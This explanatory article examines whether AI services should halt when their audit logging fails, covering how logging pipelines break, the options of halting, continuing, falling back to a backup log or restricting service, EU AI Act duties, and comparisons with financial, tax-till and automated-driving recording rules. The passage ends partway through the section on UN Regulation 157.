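# Halting AI services when audit logging fails

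## What an audit log does and how it can fail

An audit log is a record that an organisation keeps so that other people can later establish what a system did, for whom and when. The *audit log* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives two definitions, "a chronological record of system activities" and a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. In an AI service, the activities are requests, answers and any actions the model takes through other software. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging with a sample on iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* page, lists the usual parts of an entry as a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the content and a severity level.

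Separate software writes the audit log while the model is serving, and that software can fail while the model keeps working. Someone then has to decide whether the service should continue. Under the rule called "halt on audit failure", a system stops when it cannot write its audit log. Whether a deployed model should follow that rule depends mostly on what the missing records were for and what the operator could do instead of stopping.

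### A lender with one model and three functions

For example, a European lender might use one model to score credit applications, answer customers' questions and drive an agent (an AI system that acts through other software). The agent changes payment details, such as the bank account that receives a loan. Every request produces one 20 KB record.

| Function | Requests per second | Records per day | Data per day |
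|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 4 | 345,600 | 6.9 GB |
| Customer question assistant | 45 | 3,888,000 | 77.8 GB |
| Agent that changes payment details | 1 | 86,400 | 1.7 GB |
| Total | 50 | 4,320,000 | 86.4 GB |

The lender's logging pipeline creates each record, holds it briefly, carries it to storage and keeps it there. The pipeline and the model service are each available 99.9% of the time, or down for about 8.8 hours a year. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real lender. The assistant accounts for 90% of the data and the agent for only 2%, but one wrong change by the agent can send a loan to a thief.

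### What the lender loses with the log

Losing the audit log does not change the model's answers. An applicant who gets a credit score while the log is down gets the same score as on any other day and notices nothing. But the lender cannot later investigate that score, correct it, or prove that it was sound.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case close to the lender's. A bank deploys an assistant for mortgage questions. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's guidance and then learned from the underwriters that the product did not suit their income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was serving that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who had approved the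 deployment. Ojewale and colleagues find that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Even with all of it in order, the bank would need a record of the conversation. Without one, staff could establish which assistant was live but would have only the customer's word for what it answered.

Staff also need the log to correct errors. Suppose a faulty data feed halves the recorded income of some applicants for two hours. Staff can use the log to identify those applicants and score them again. If there were no log, they would have to rescore all 28,800 applications from those two hours, assuming they still had the inputs. The log also provides proof. If a borrower denies having asked for a change of account, a lender with no record of the request cannot prove that the borrower made it.

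A record can also exist but be useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces an audit to establishing what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the system logs. If the lender requires a customer's approval before any change of account, but its records have no field for approvals, an auditor can count the changes but can't tell whether any of them broke the rule.

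Reconstructing events afterward is a poor substitute for an intact log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds statistical signals in text as a model generates it, so that an auditor can later identify which of several agents wrote each part. With all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed text to the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives. However, the operator has to install it beforehand, and Nian and colleagues say that it cannot check compliance or repair a damaged record.

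Missing records can also disrupt an agent's work. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes a missing log line as a possible "assurance gap", where the operator may lack what it needs to justify an action, recover from it or safely finish it. If the lender's agent sends a change of account, gets no reply and tries again, staff need a record to tell whether the change took effect once, twice or never. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions both while it runs and afterwards. The EU AI Act also requires automatic recording of events for systems in its "high-risk" categories, which carry its strictest operating duties.

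### Telemetry and safety filters

Most of the data that operators of AI services usually collect is performance telemetry, which engineers use to keep a service fast and affordable, rather than an audit log. *AI Trust OS* (2026) reports that common monitoring platforms capture trace records, evaluation results, usage statistics and response times, but capture inputs and outputs only in some configurations.

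*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for scientific computing, shows that a service can collect telemetry without recording what users asked. Studio always collects usage figures for each user, but it collects the text of prompts and the details that the assistant passes to its tools only for users who have opted in. It treats a consent setting that it cannot read as a refusal. This is a sensible privacy choice for a research facility, but a lender with the same arrangement could have a dashboard showing normal operation and no record of what a given customer had asked.

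Telemetry also tolerates loss better than an audit log does. Losing a random 1% of response-time measurements hardly changes the average, but losing 1% of the lender's audit records leaves 43,200 requests a day without a record, and any of them may be the one in dispute. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes audit records from telemetry by who reads them, describing an audit record as evidence for the auditor, the regulator and incident responders.

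A live safety filter, unlike an audit log, inspects a request, an answer or an action as it passes and can block it. One component can both filter and keep records. Nian and colleagues describe their own system, Aegis, which stands between a model and its tools. It allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They argue that a system that blocks actions still needs auditing, to trace the actions it allowed and explain the ones it blocked.

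When a filter breaks, harmful output can reach people at once, whereas a broken log doesn't make the output worse but causes harm later, when nobody can find out what happened or put it right. The case for halting is therefore less obvious for a log than for a filter.

### The path of one record

In their draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) divide log management into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. They ask organisations to decide in advance how to handle errors in generation, storage and transfer, but leave the method to each organisation. According to NIST's *Log Management* page, the institute is still addressing public comments on the draft.

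For an AI service, it is more useful to divide audit logging into five stages (creation, spooling, transport, central storage and search indexing), because each tends to fail in its own way. Suppose a borrower asks the lender's AI agent at 14:02 to change the account that receives her loan, and the agent does so.

The serving software creates the record by assembling the time, the borrower, the model version, the request, the answer and the change. If the code that does this hits an error, and the surrounding program catches the error and carries on, the borrower gets her confirmation but no record is created. This is silent loss, in which records go missing without any component reporting an error.

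The finished record goes first to a spool, local storage that holds records until the central log can accept them. The typical failure here is a full disk. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, which reproduces NIST's security control on logging failures, lists exhausted storage capacity alongside software and hardware errors. The lender produces 1 MB of records a second, so a spool with 20 GB free fills in about five and a half hours once records stop leaving it. Some spools are only queues in a program's memory, and a crash empties them. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* guide, written for an open-source log collector, describes such a queue and identifies an unavailable destination and a collector crash as the two main dangers to its data. An operator may also configure a queue that is not running. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, warns that the sending queue in its log-shipping agent is off by default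 and that all other queue settings have no effect until someone turns it on.

The record then travels from the spool across the network to a collector, a program that receives records from many machines and passes them on. If the collector has crashed, the sender usually gets an error quickly, but a freeze is harder to detect. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, injected both kinds of fault into a database that holds audit records. When the database was frozen, the network connection stayed up but nothing answered. A sender in that position detects the failure only when its own time limit runs out.

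The collector then writes the record to central storage. A sink is any destination for log records, such as a file, a database or a remote collector. Sinks commonly require a credential, and credentials expire. Many organisations send everything through a single gateway. Luna writes in a guide on Elastic's site that the main reason is often to isolate credentials, so that only the gateway holds the keys to the storage behind it. This is good security practice, but it also means that one expired key can stop the records of all three of the lender's functions at once, while every machine appears to be working.

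Finally, the storage system adds the record to a search index so that an investigator can find it by the borrower's name. The usual problem at this step is slow indexing. Elastic lists an undersized cluster as the most frequent cause of persistent export failures. When the index cannot keep up, the queue in front of it fills and the collector starts to reject data, so records can be lost before they reach the index.

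If the lender stores records first and indexes them afterwards, a slow index only makes the 14:02 record hard to find for a while. This delay is different from a gap, which is a period or set of requests for which required records are missing. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, has operators record network interruption, database failure and index lag separately. An investigator who finds nothing under the borrower's name will want to know which one caused this.

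A record can also be lost silently after storage has accepted it. In Shaw's example, an agent issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the refund. The records form a hash chain, in which each record carries a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the one before, so changes to old records can be detected. After the restart, the shortened chain still passes its checks because only records at the end are missing and the remaining ones still match.

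The refund is hypothetical, but Shaw also produced the effect on a laptop. Shaw set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, then killed the database in each of five runs. Every run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, yet every chain still verified. Five runs with the normal, slower setting lost nothing. The experiment shows that a log can be free of tampering and still incomplete, and that the log alone may not reveal the gap. Shaw found the missing decisions by comparing the chain with the clients' own notes of what they had received.

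### Four responses

Once the lender knows that records are failing, it has four possible responses.

- It can halt. All three functions stop until the log works again.
- It can continue without records, at a cost of 180,000 unrecorded requests an hour.
- It can continue on a backup log, a second and often simpler record that stands in while the main one is unavailable.
- It can offer restricted service, which means switching off the functions whose records it cannot keep and running the others.

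NIST's control is similar. In the text on CSF Tools, an organisation must alert designated people within a set time and then take whatever further action it has chosen, which may depend on the type, location and severity of the failure. It may shut the system down, stop generating records, overwrite the oldest ones, or do nothing beyond the alert. Overwriting is a way of continuing without records, since it loses earlier records instead of new ones. One optional addition to the control provides for alternate logging. Another calls for full shutdown, partial shutdown or a degraded mode unless an alternate log exists.

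A spool keeps the full 20 KB record for later delivery to the main log, whereas a backup log stands in for the main log and holds a record the lender can still write. Each record might be half a kilobyte, with the time, customer, function and outcome, which comes to 90 MB an hour for the whole service. It would show that the agent changed the borrower's account at 14:02, but not the exchange that led to the change. The backup log must also be unaffected by the fault that stopped the main log. If that fault was a full disk, a backup log on the same disk would not help.

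*OpenAgenet* gives a clear example of restricted service. When part of the network is down, a node may keep displaying an old snapshot, marked with its age. If the node cannot confirm critical evidence, however, any attempt to register a resource, change a node's authorisation or verify an agent before a high-risk call must fail or wait. The equivalent for the lender would be to let the assistant keep answering questions but stop the agent from changing payment details.

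All four involve the same choice, which engineers describe as failing closed (refusing service when a supporting component fails) or failing open (continuing service). Tallam traces failing closed to fail-safe defaults, an old principle of computer security, and applies it strictly, allowing no action unless every relevant control has positively cleared it. Failing open can still leave some record. In the system that Shaw tested, a client set to fail open saves a gap marker to its own disk before letting the call run. The marker notes that the call ran without a recorded decision, so an auditor can at least count such calls afterwards. The terms apply to each function separately, so a lender in restricted service fails closed for the agent and, if the assistant's records are failing too, open for the assistant.

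An operator that has chosen none of the four will get whichever one its software happens to produce, which may differ from fault to fault. The draft ISO/IEC standard on iTeh Standards would make the choice explicit by requiring the technical documentation to specify how failures are handled. It gives the example of how the AI system reacts when log memory overloads.

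## What the EU AI Act requires when logs are missing

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging and companies to keep the logs, but no article requires a company to stop such a system because its log has failed. The Act can still indirectly require a company to stop, usually because the system's instructions forbid use without logging or because the company already suspects that the system is doing harm.

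### Dates and parties

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until someone changes its design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment did not change the articles on logging, which keep their original wording in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

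The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A lender that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, while a lender that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a lender that repurposes a general-purpose AI system for credit scoring is also both, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

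The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring for loans as an example of a high-risk use. Answering customers' questions and changing payment details are not in themselves on the list of high-risk uses. The Act therefore does not require logging for the lender's agent, and any such requirement must come from other law, such as the financial rules in the next section.

### What the articles on logs require

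According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act does not list the fields a credit-scoring log should contain. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from before the Omnibus, advises providers to derive them from their risk assessment.

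Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They need to explain what to do when the logging mechanisms fail only if a failed log is such a circumstance.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may set a different period. The lender's credit scoring produces about 63 million records, or 1.3 TB, in six months.

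These retention duties cover only logs that exist, so if the serving software never creates a record, only Article 12 is in question. If the software creates a record and a crashed spool then loses it, the lender has lost a log it controlled, which looks much more like a breach of the retention duties. Overwriting the oldest records to make room is worse still if their retention period has not ended, because the lender then avoids a gap of uncertain legal status by committing a fairly clear breach.

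Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. One way to achieve this is technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup log would fit that description, and a rule that halts the system when audit logging fails might too. But the word "may" permits such plans without requiring them, and a system that stops whenever its log stops is arguably less resilient than one that carries on. Article 15 is therefore a good reason to prepare for a log failure, but it does little to settle what the response should be.

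The Act contains explicit stop rules for other situations. Police who use a biometric system to search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation, and under Article 26(10) they must stop "with immediate effect" if the authority refuses it. Article 26(8) bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU database. The legislators evidently could have written a similar rule for logs, but they did not. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to halt a system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar, as appropriate and proportionate. The lender's staff should therefore be able to halt credit scoring, but the Act does not require them to do so when logging fails.

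### Whether an outage breaches Article 12

Article 12 can be read in two ways. It may require only that a system be designed to be able to log, in which case the system complies even while its log storage is down. Or it may require the system to actually record throughout its life, in which case any gap is a breach.

The wording of Article 12 suggests that it requires the capability to log rather than actual logs. The system must "allow for" recording, and its capabilities must "enable" it. The article is also among the requirements that a provider must meet before sale, while the duties to keep actual logs are elsewhere. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, similarly describes Article 12 as a duty to equip systems with logging mechanisms that can capture events throughout their operation.

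The reading that logging must be continuous rests on the phrase "over the lifetime of the system" and on the article's purpose, traceability. If a system runs for an hour without records, nobody can later trace what it did or include that hour in monitoring. The appliedAI Institute comes close to this reading when it defines record-keeping as a practice that runs throughout the system's lifetime and includes collecting and storing data as well as having the capability to do so.

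The capability reading fits the text better. "Over the lifetime" can sensibly be read as requiring that the system keep its ability to log, so that an update in the third year does not remove it. If the legislators had wanted uninterrupted recording, the obvious wording would have been "shall record". The appliedAI Institute's definition is a working description for engineers and does not discuss outages. The argument from purpose still has some force, because a capability that is often unavailable gives little traceability.

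For the same reason, the capability reading protects operators less than it first appears to. Some outages show that the system never had the capability. If the provider ships a system that loses its queued log entries at every crash, or that ignores logging errors and keeps running, the system does not allow for recording under conditions it will inevitably face. The frequency of failures also matters. It would be odd to call the lender's 8.8 hours of downtime a year a lack of capability, but a log that failed every week would be much harder to defend.

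Official guidance may eventually settle the point. The amended Article 96 calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on the duties of deployers in Article 26. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on both subjects among those the Commission planned for 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, covers which systems count as high-risk but not how they should log. No Commission guidance on logging outages appears to exist yet.

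Even if the continuity reading is right and every gap is a breach, the Act does not automatically require the provider to disable the system. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately take corrective action to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Repairing the log brings the system back into conformity, though the case for disabling the system grows the longer the repair takes. Article 20 binds only providers, so if a lender bought its system, the decision under that article belongs to the provider.

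### Records of what people did

An operator also has to know which records Article 12 covers before it can tell whether any are missing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together on high-risk decisions. Many serious failures, on this account, come from confusion over who was responsible for what. The paper proposes a minimum log that would also record:

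- transfers of authority between people and the system;
- the system's declared role and the role it played in practice;
- the points at which a human exercised oversight;
- attempts to repair misunderstandings;
- signs of whether people and the system were working from the same facts;
- who owned the final decision.

If one of the lender's loan officers overrides a low score, a log of the model's inputs and outputs would not show who approved the loan or why. If the paper is right, a failure in the officers' case software would leave a gap in the Article 12 record even if the model's log were complete, so an operator deciding whether to halt would have to monitor both the case software and the model's log.

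There is little evidence for this. The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. Neither example tests the EU Act. But Article 12 ties logging to the deployer's monitoring, and a lender probably could not monitor credit decisions properly without knowing when its staff overrode the model. The argument seems sound for overrides and final decisions, but it is less clear that the Act requires a record of every misunderstanding.

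### Remote biometric identification

The continuity reading is strongest for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Article 12(3) sets a minimum log for these systems:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked its input;
- the input data that led to a match;
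- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Here the logging capabilities must "provide" the recording of "each use", which comes closer than "enable" to requiring an actual record. The last item also supports a separate safeguard in Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. Without the log, the deployer would struggle to show that both checks had happened.

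Police who use these systems on recorded footage must also document each use in the case file. An officer could do that by hand during an outage, but a handwritten note would not replace the automatic record that Article 12 requires. Even for these systems, the Act does not require a halt. An operator would still be wise to treat a failed log as a reason to stop, because every search made during the outage lacks a record whose individual fields the Act specifies. The lender is unlikely to face this problem, because a face check that only confirms that a customer is who they claim to be falls outside the category.

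### How an outage can lead to a duty to stop

The provider's instructions can give a deployer a more direct reason to stop. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a system in accordance with its instructions. If those instructions forbid use without a working log, a lender that knowingly carries on is in breach, however Article 12 is interpreted. A lender that loses records for ten minutes before anyone notices is less likely to be in breach if its measures for detecting the loss were reasonable.

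Much then depends on how the clause is worded. "Logging must be enabled at all times" leaves open whether a local spool counts as logging. Wording such as "Suspend scoring when neither the central log nor the local spool can accept records" avoids that ambiguity. A deployer should look for this clause before buying the system and ask the provider to clarify it if it is ambiguous, because there will be little time to argue about its meaning during an outage.

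Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may result in a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1). The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Article 79(1) takes its definition of risk from EU product law. Broadly, the system must have the potential to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

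A missing log does not harm anyone in that sense, and ignorance alone is a weak "reason to consider" that a system is dangerous. If a lender's credit scoring was behaving normally at 13:59 and the log fails at 14:00, the model has not changed. The position is different if the lender already had grounds for concern, for example if several women had complained of lower scores than men with similar finances and the log failed before staff could investigate. If records from before the outage show that the complaints are unfounded, the lender can continue scoring. If the records support the complaints or don't settle the matter, the lender has a reason to suspect discrimination and cannot check the scores it is now producing, so it should suspend scoring. That duty arises from the suspected discrimination rather than the outage, though a working log might have shown that suspension was unnecessary.

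According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law fulfil the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The more natural reading is that this exception does not cover the duty to suspend, because it refers only to "the monitoring obligation" and the duty to suspend is in a separate sentence of the same subparagraph. A bank could argue that the exception covers the whole subparagraph, but it would be rash to keep a suspect model running on that basis. The Act also requires financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the documentation required by financial law, so that law also affects what a bank must do about missing logs.

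### Incident reports and fines

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A logging outage does not qualify on its own, but it can make an incident much harder to investigate, and it does not extend the reporting deadline. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and takes on the Article 73 duties itself if it cannot reach the provider.

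Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for breaching most operator duties, including those on logging, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so their maximum is 3% once turnover exceeds €500 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and to the "small mid-caps" that the Omnibus added. Under the amended Article 99, national penalties may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures. A short outage that the operator noticed, recorded and repaired seems unlikely to attract a fine near the maximum.

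Concealing a gap is a separate offence. An authority can demand access to the logs that a provider controls, and replying to a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A lender that hands over its March log without mentioning that two hours are missing could be fined for the omission, even if the gap itself was excusable.

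### Standards still in draft

Providers will mostly look to technical standards for the detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal, is presumed under the Act to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of these standards, on quality management. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, lists the delay among the reasons for amending the Act.

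Two draft standards concern logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one maps that content to the Act and so creates the presumption of conformity. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. iTeh Standards lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

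The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 leans toward the capability reading. It requires logging functions to "enable" the recording of relevant events, the same verb the Act uses, and lets designers choose those events according to risk. It also requires the technical documentation to justify resource limits such as storage capacity, which would include the size of a spool.

Clause 6.4, on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, is probably the most relevant to an outage. But the free sample on iTeh Standards breaks off in clause 6.2 and includes only the heading of clause 6.4, in the table of contents. The heading suggests that a designer should arrange for the logger to be monitored, but it doesn't indicate whether a fault in the logger should stop the AI system. The sample also omits the text of clauses 7 to 9. According to VDE's summary, clause 8 (error records) covers retries, fallback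 mechanisms, escalation and recovery steps, and clause 9 calls for persistent storage and secure backups for logs that the law requires.

VDE lists topics covered by prEN 18229-1 but doesn't reproduce any clauses. The topics include events for the deployer's monitoring, special provisions for remote biometric identification, and the content of instructions for use. If the final standard requires instructions for use to cover log failure, many more deployers will have a clear rule to follow, and in some cases that rule will be to stop using the system.

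### The lender's credit scoring

Suppose the lender is a bank that bought its credit-scoring system and put it into service in 2028. At 09:00 one morning its central log storage fails. Records from all three functions collect in a shared spool with 20 GB free, which fills at about 14:30. Until then, records reach central storage late but none are missing, so the Act gives the lender no reason to stop. If it had reserved the spool for credit scoring, the only function whose records the Act requires, the same 20 GB would have lasted about 69 hours.

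From 14:30 the lender loses the records of 14,400 credit applications an hour. What it must do depends on the circumstances.

| Situation when the spool is full | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The instructions forbid scoring without a log | Stop scoring, under Article 26(1) |
| The instructions do not cover outages, and the lender has reason to suspect discrimination | Suspend scoring and inform the provider and the authority, under Article 26(5) |
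| The instructions do not cover outages, and the lender has no sign of a fault in the model | No duty to stop |
| The lender is also the provider, and a design flaw caused the outage | Take corrective action at once, by repair, disabling or other means, under Article 20 |

The third situation is probably the most common, and there the Act leaves the lender to decide whether to halt. Continuing without logs still carries legal risk, because applicants can complain to the authority and, under Article 86, obtain explanations of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. An applicant refused at 15:00 may ask for an explanation months later, when the lender has no record of the inputs or the score.

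The lender can at least make the decision before an outage occurs. Article 27 requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and to set out what they will do if the risks materialise. A rule for log failures, with a time limit and a named person who can halt scoring, would fit in that assessment. If the lender is also the provider, the rule also belongs in its risk management under Article 9, since faults such as a full disk or an expired credential are easy to foresee.

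## What financial and transport rules require when recording fails

Financial and transport regulators have dealt with broken recorders for much longer than AI regulators have, and most of their rules let the activity continue. The clearest exception is a United Nations rule on automated driving, under which a car may steer itself only if its data recorder works. Rules for aircraft, trucks and German shop tills allow work to continue without the normal record, but only for a limited time or under certain conditions.

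Few of these rules bind the lender. They matter to it mainly as precedents, because the EU AI Act leaves most operators to decide whether to halt. A precedent is useful only if the reason for the rule also applies to an AI service, and in several cases it applies only in part.

### Fines for missing records

A law can enforce a recording duty by penalizing missing records or by banning operation without them. During an outage, a firm that faces only a penalty can keep operating, repair the log and answer for the missing records later, but a firm that faces a ban has to stop. Financial rules mostly rely on penalties.

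Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a good example. It binds broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, and it covers records ranging from customer account details to compliance manuals. Paragraph (f), in the text on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, sets the conditions for keeping these records electronically. The system must do one of two things:

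- keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change to a record and every deletion, with enough information to re-create the original;
- store records only in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase.

According to an SEC compliance guide, brokers that kept electronic records previously had to use the non-erasable format, and the amended rule lets them use the audit trail instead. The Federal Register published the amendments, which also dealt with backup systems, on 3 November 2022.

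The SEC's "audit trail" is narrower than an audit log because it tracks only what happens to a record after the system has stored it. It would show that someone altered a trade record, but not that a trade was never recorded. The system must also verify automatically that it stores and retains records completely and accurately, which should catch some losses in storage. If a broker's software never creates a record, that failure falls under a companion rule, 17a-3, which requires the broker to make the record.

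The most useful part of paragraph (f) for an AI operator is the duty to have redundancy. A broker must either run a backup recordkeeping system that holds a redundant set of records in case the original becomes "temporarily or permanently inaccessible", or use other redundancy designed to ensure access. The backup system has to meet the paragraph's other requirements and hold the required records, so a minimal backup log with half a kilobyte per request would probably not qualify. A backup that copies everything from the main system will miss any record the main system never received. Sending each record to both systems from the start avoids this.

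Besides preserving records, brokers must be ready at all times to produce any of them immediately for SEC staff and certain other regulators. A broker with no other way to reach its records could therefore be in breach during a storage outage, even if no records were lost. The AI Act is less strict about such delays. A broker that hires an outside company to store its records is still responsible for them.

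Paragraph (f) does not require a broker to stop trading when its recording system fails, and it provides no grace period. A broker with missing records faces enforcement. In December 2021, for example, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent on personal devices. The firm also had to hire a compliance consultant, but it did not have to stop trading. Penalties on that scale give a broker a strong reason to invest in its recording system, but much less guidance on what to do when the system breaks during the trading day.

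The same is true of the AI guidance from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers. In a 2024 notice on generative AI, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral, so a chatbot's message to a customer is subject to the same rules as an employee's. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use and when. These suggestions don't create a new legal duty or include a procedure for an outage. But a broker must still keep any prompt or answer that is a business communication covered by Rule 17a-4.

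### Telephone orders and logging failures in the EU

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, comes closer to restricting unrecorded business. Investment firms must record client orders and the related telephone conversations and electronic communications. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. Article 16(7) requires firms to take "all reasonable steps" to record calls, so a recorder failure is not automatically a breach.

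The same article contains two related restrictions, but neither covers a firm whose own recorder breaks down. A firm may not take telephone orders from clients whom it has not told about the recording. It must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from conducting such business on private devices that it cannot record. This second restriction suggests that the legislators wanted to keep orders on channels that a firm can record. If the telephone recorder is down and email still works, a firm that carries on taking telephone orders will struggle to argue that it took all reasonable steps.

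By March 2020, the pandemic had sent many traders home, and some firms could not record their calls. That month, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, accepted that recording might not be practicable in such exceptional circumstances. It expected firms to consider alternatives, such as taking written notes after telling the client that the call was not being recorded. It also expected them to monitor the orders concerned more closely, review them later, and resume recording as soon as possible.

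ESMA's statement is a useful model for a backup log because it pairs the weaker record with extra checking. Notes are less reliable than a recording, so somebody reviews the trades afterwards. The statement is a weak precedent for an ordinary outage, though, because ESMA was responding to a sudden change in working conditions across a whole industry. A firm that let its storage fill up would find it hard to claim the same leniency.

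MiFID II would apply to the lender only if it also offered investment services, such as taking orders for funds through its assistant. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more likely to apply, because it has covered banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. A technical standard under DORA, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, requires firms to log events such as system access, system changes, system operations and network traffic. Article 12 of the standard also requires measures to detect when logging systems fail.

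This is the most direct logging duty on the lender's agent, which the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. If the lender is a bank, it needs a way to detect that the agent's log has failed, but Article 12 does not specify what the bank must do next. DORA also requires firms to plan for the continuity of critical or important functions, which makes an automatic halt harder to justify for a function that customers depend on. A bank could reasonably stop an agent that changes account details, but stopping all payments because one log had failed might cause a serious operational incident.

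### Shop tills whose security module fails

An electronic cash register is more like an AI service than a car or an aircraft is. It handles many short transactions, and anyone who wants to cheat has a reason to lose some of the records. German tax law therefore requires electronic cash registers to use a certified security module, which signs transaction data so that tax inspectors can detect later changes.

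If only the module fails, tax offices do not object to the shop using the till until it has fixed the fault, according to the Federal Ministry of Finance's guidance on section 146a of the Fiscal Code. The shop must document the time and cause of the outage. It must also keep issuing receipts, and these must show the outage, for example through a missing transaction number. There is no fixed number of days for the repair, but the shop must act on the fault without delay.

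The rule does allow continued use with documentation, but the permission is narrow because the till still records each sale when the module is down. The shop loses only the protection against tampering. The equivalent for the lender would be a failure of the service that signs its log entries or links them in a hash chain, while complete records continued to reach storage. The lender could then defend continuing fairly easily, especially if it marked the unsigned entries and sent copies to a system that its own staff could not alter.

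The German rule offers little support for continuing to operate when the records themselves are being lost. A shop whose whole till has failed cannot rely on the concession for a failed module and has to record its takings in some other way.

The mark on the receipt is worth copying in either case, because it gives thousands of customers evidence of the outage, so the shop cannot later claim that the module was working. The lender could likewise add a reference to its confirmation of each change of account, with a visible marker when the normal record was unavailable.

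### Cars that may not steer themselves without a recorder

The strictest rule concerns automated lane keeping. According to *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), such a system controls a car's speed and steering within its lane for extended periods, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. Drivers can use it only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021.

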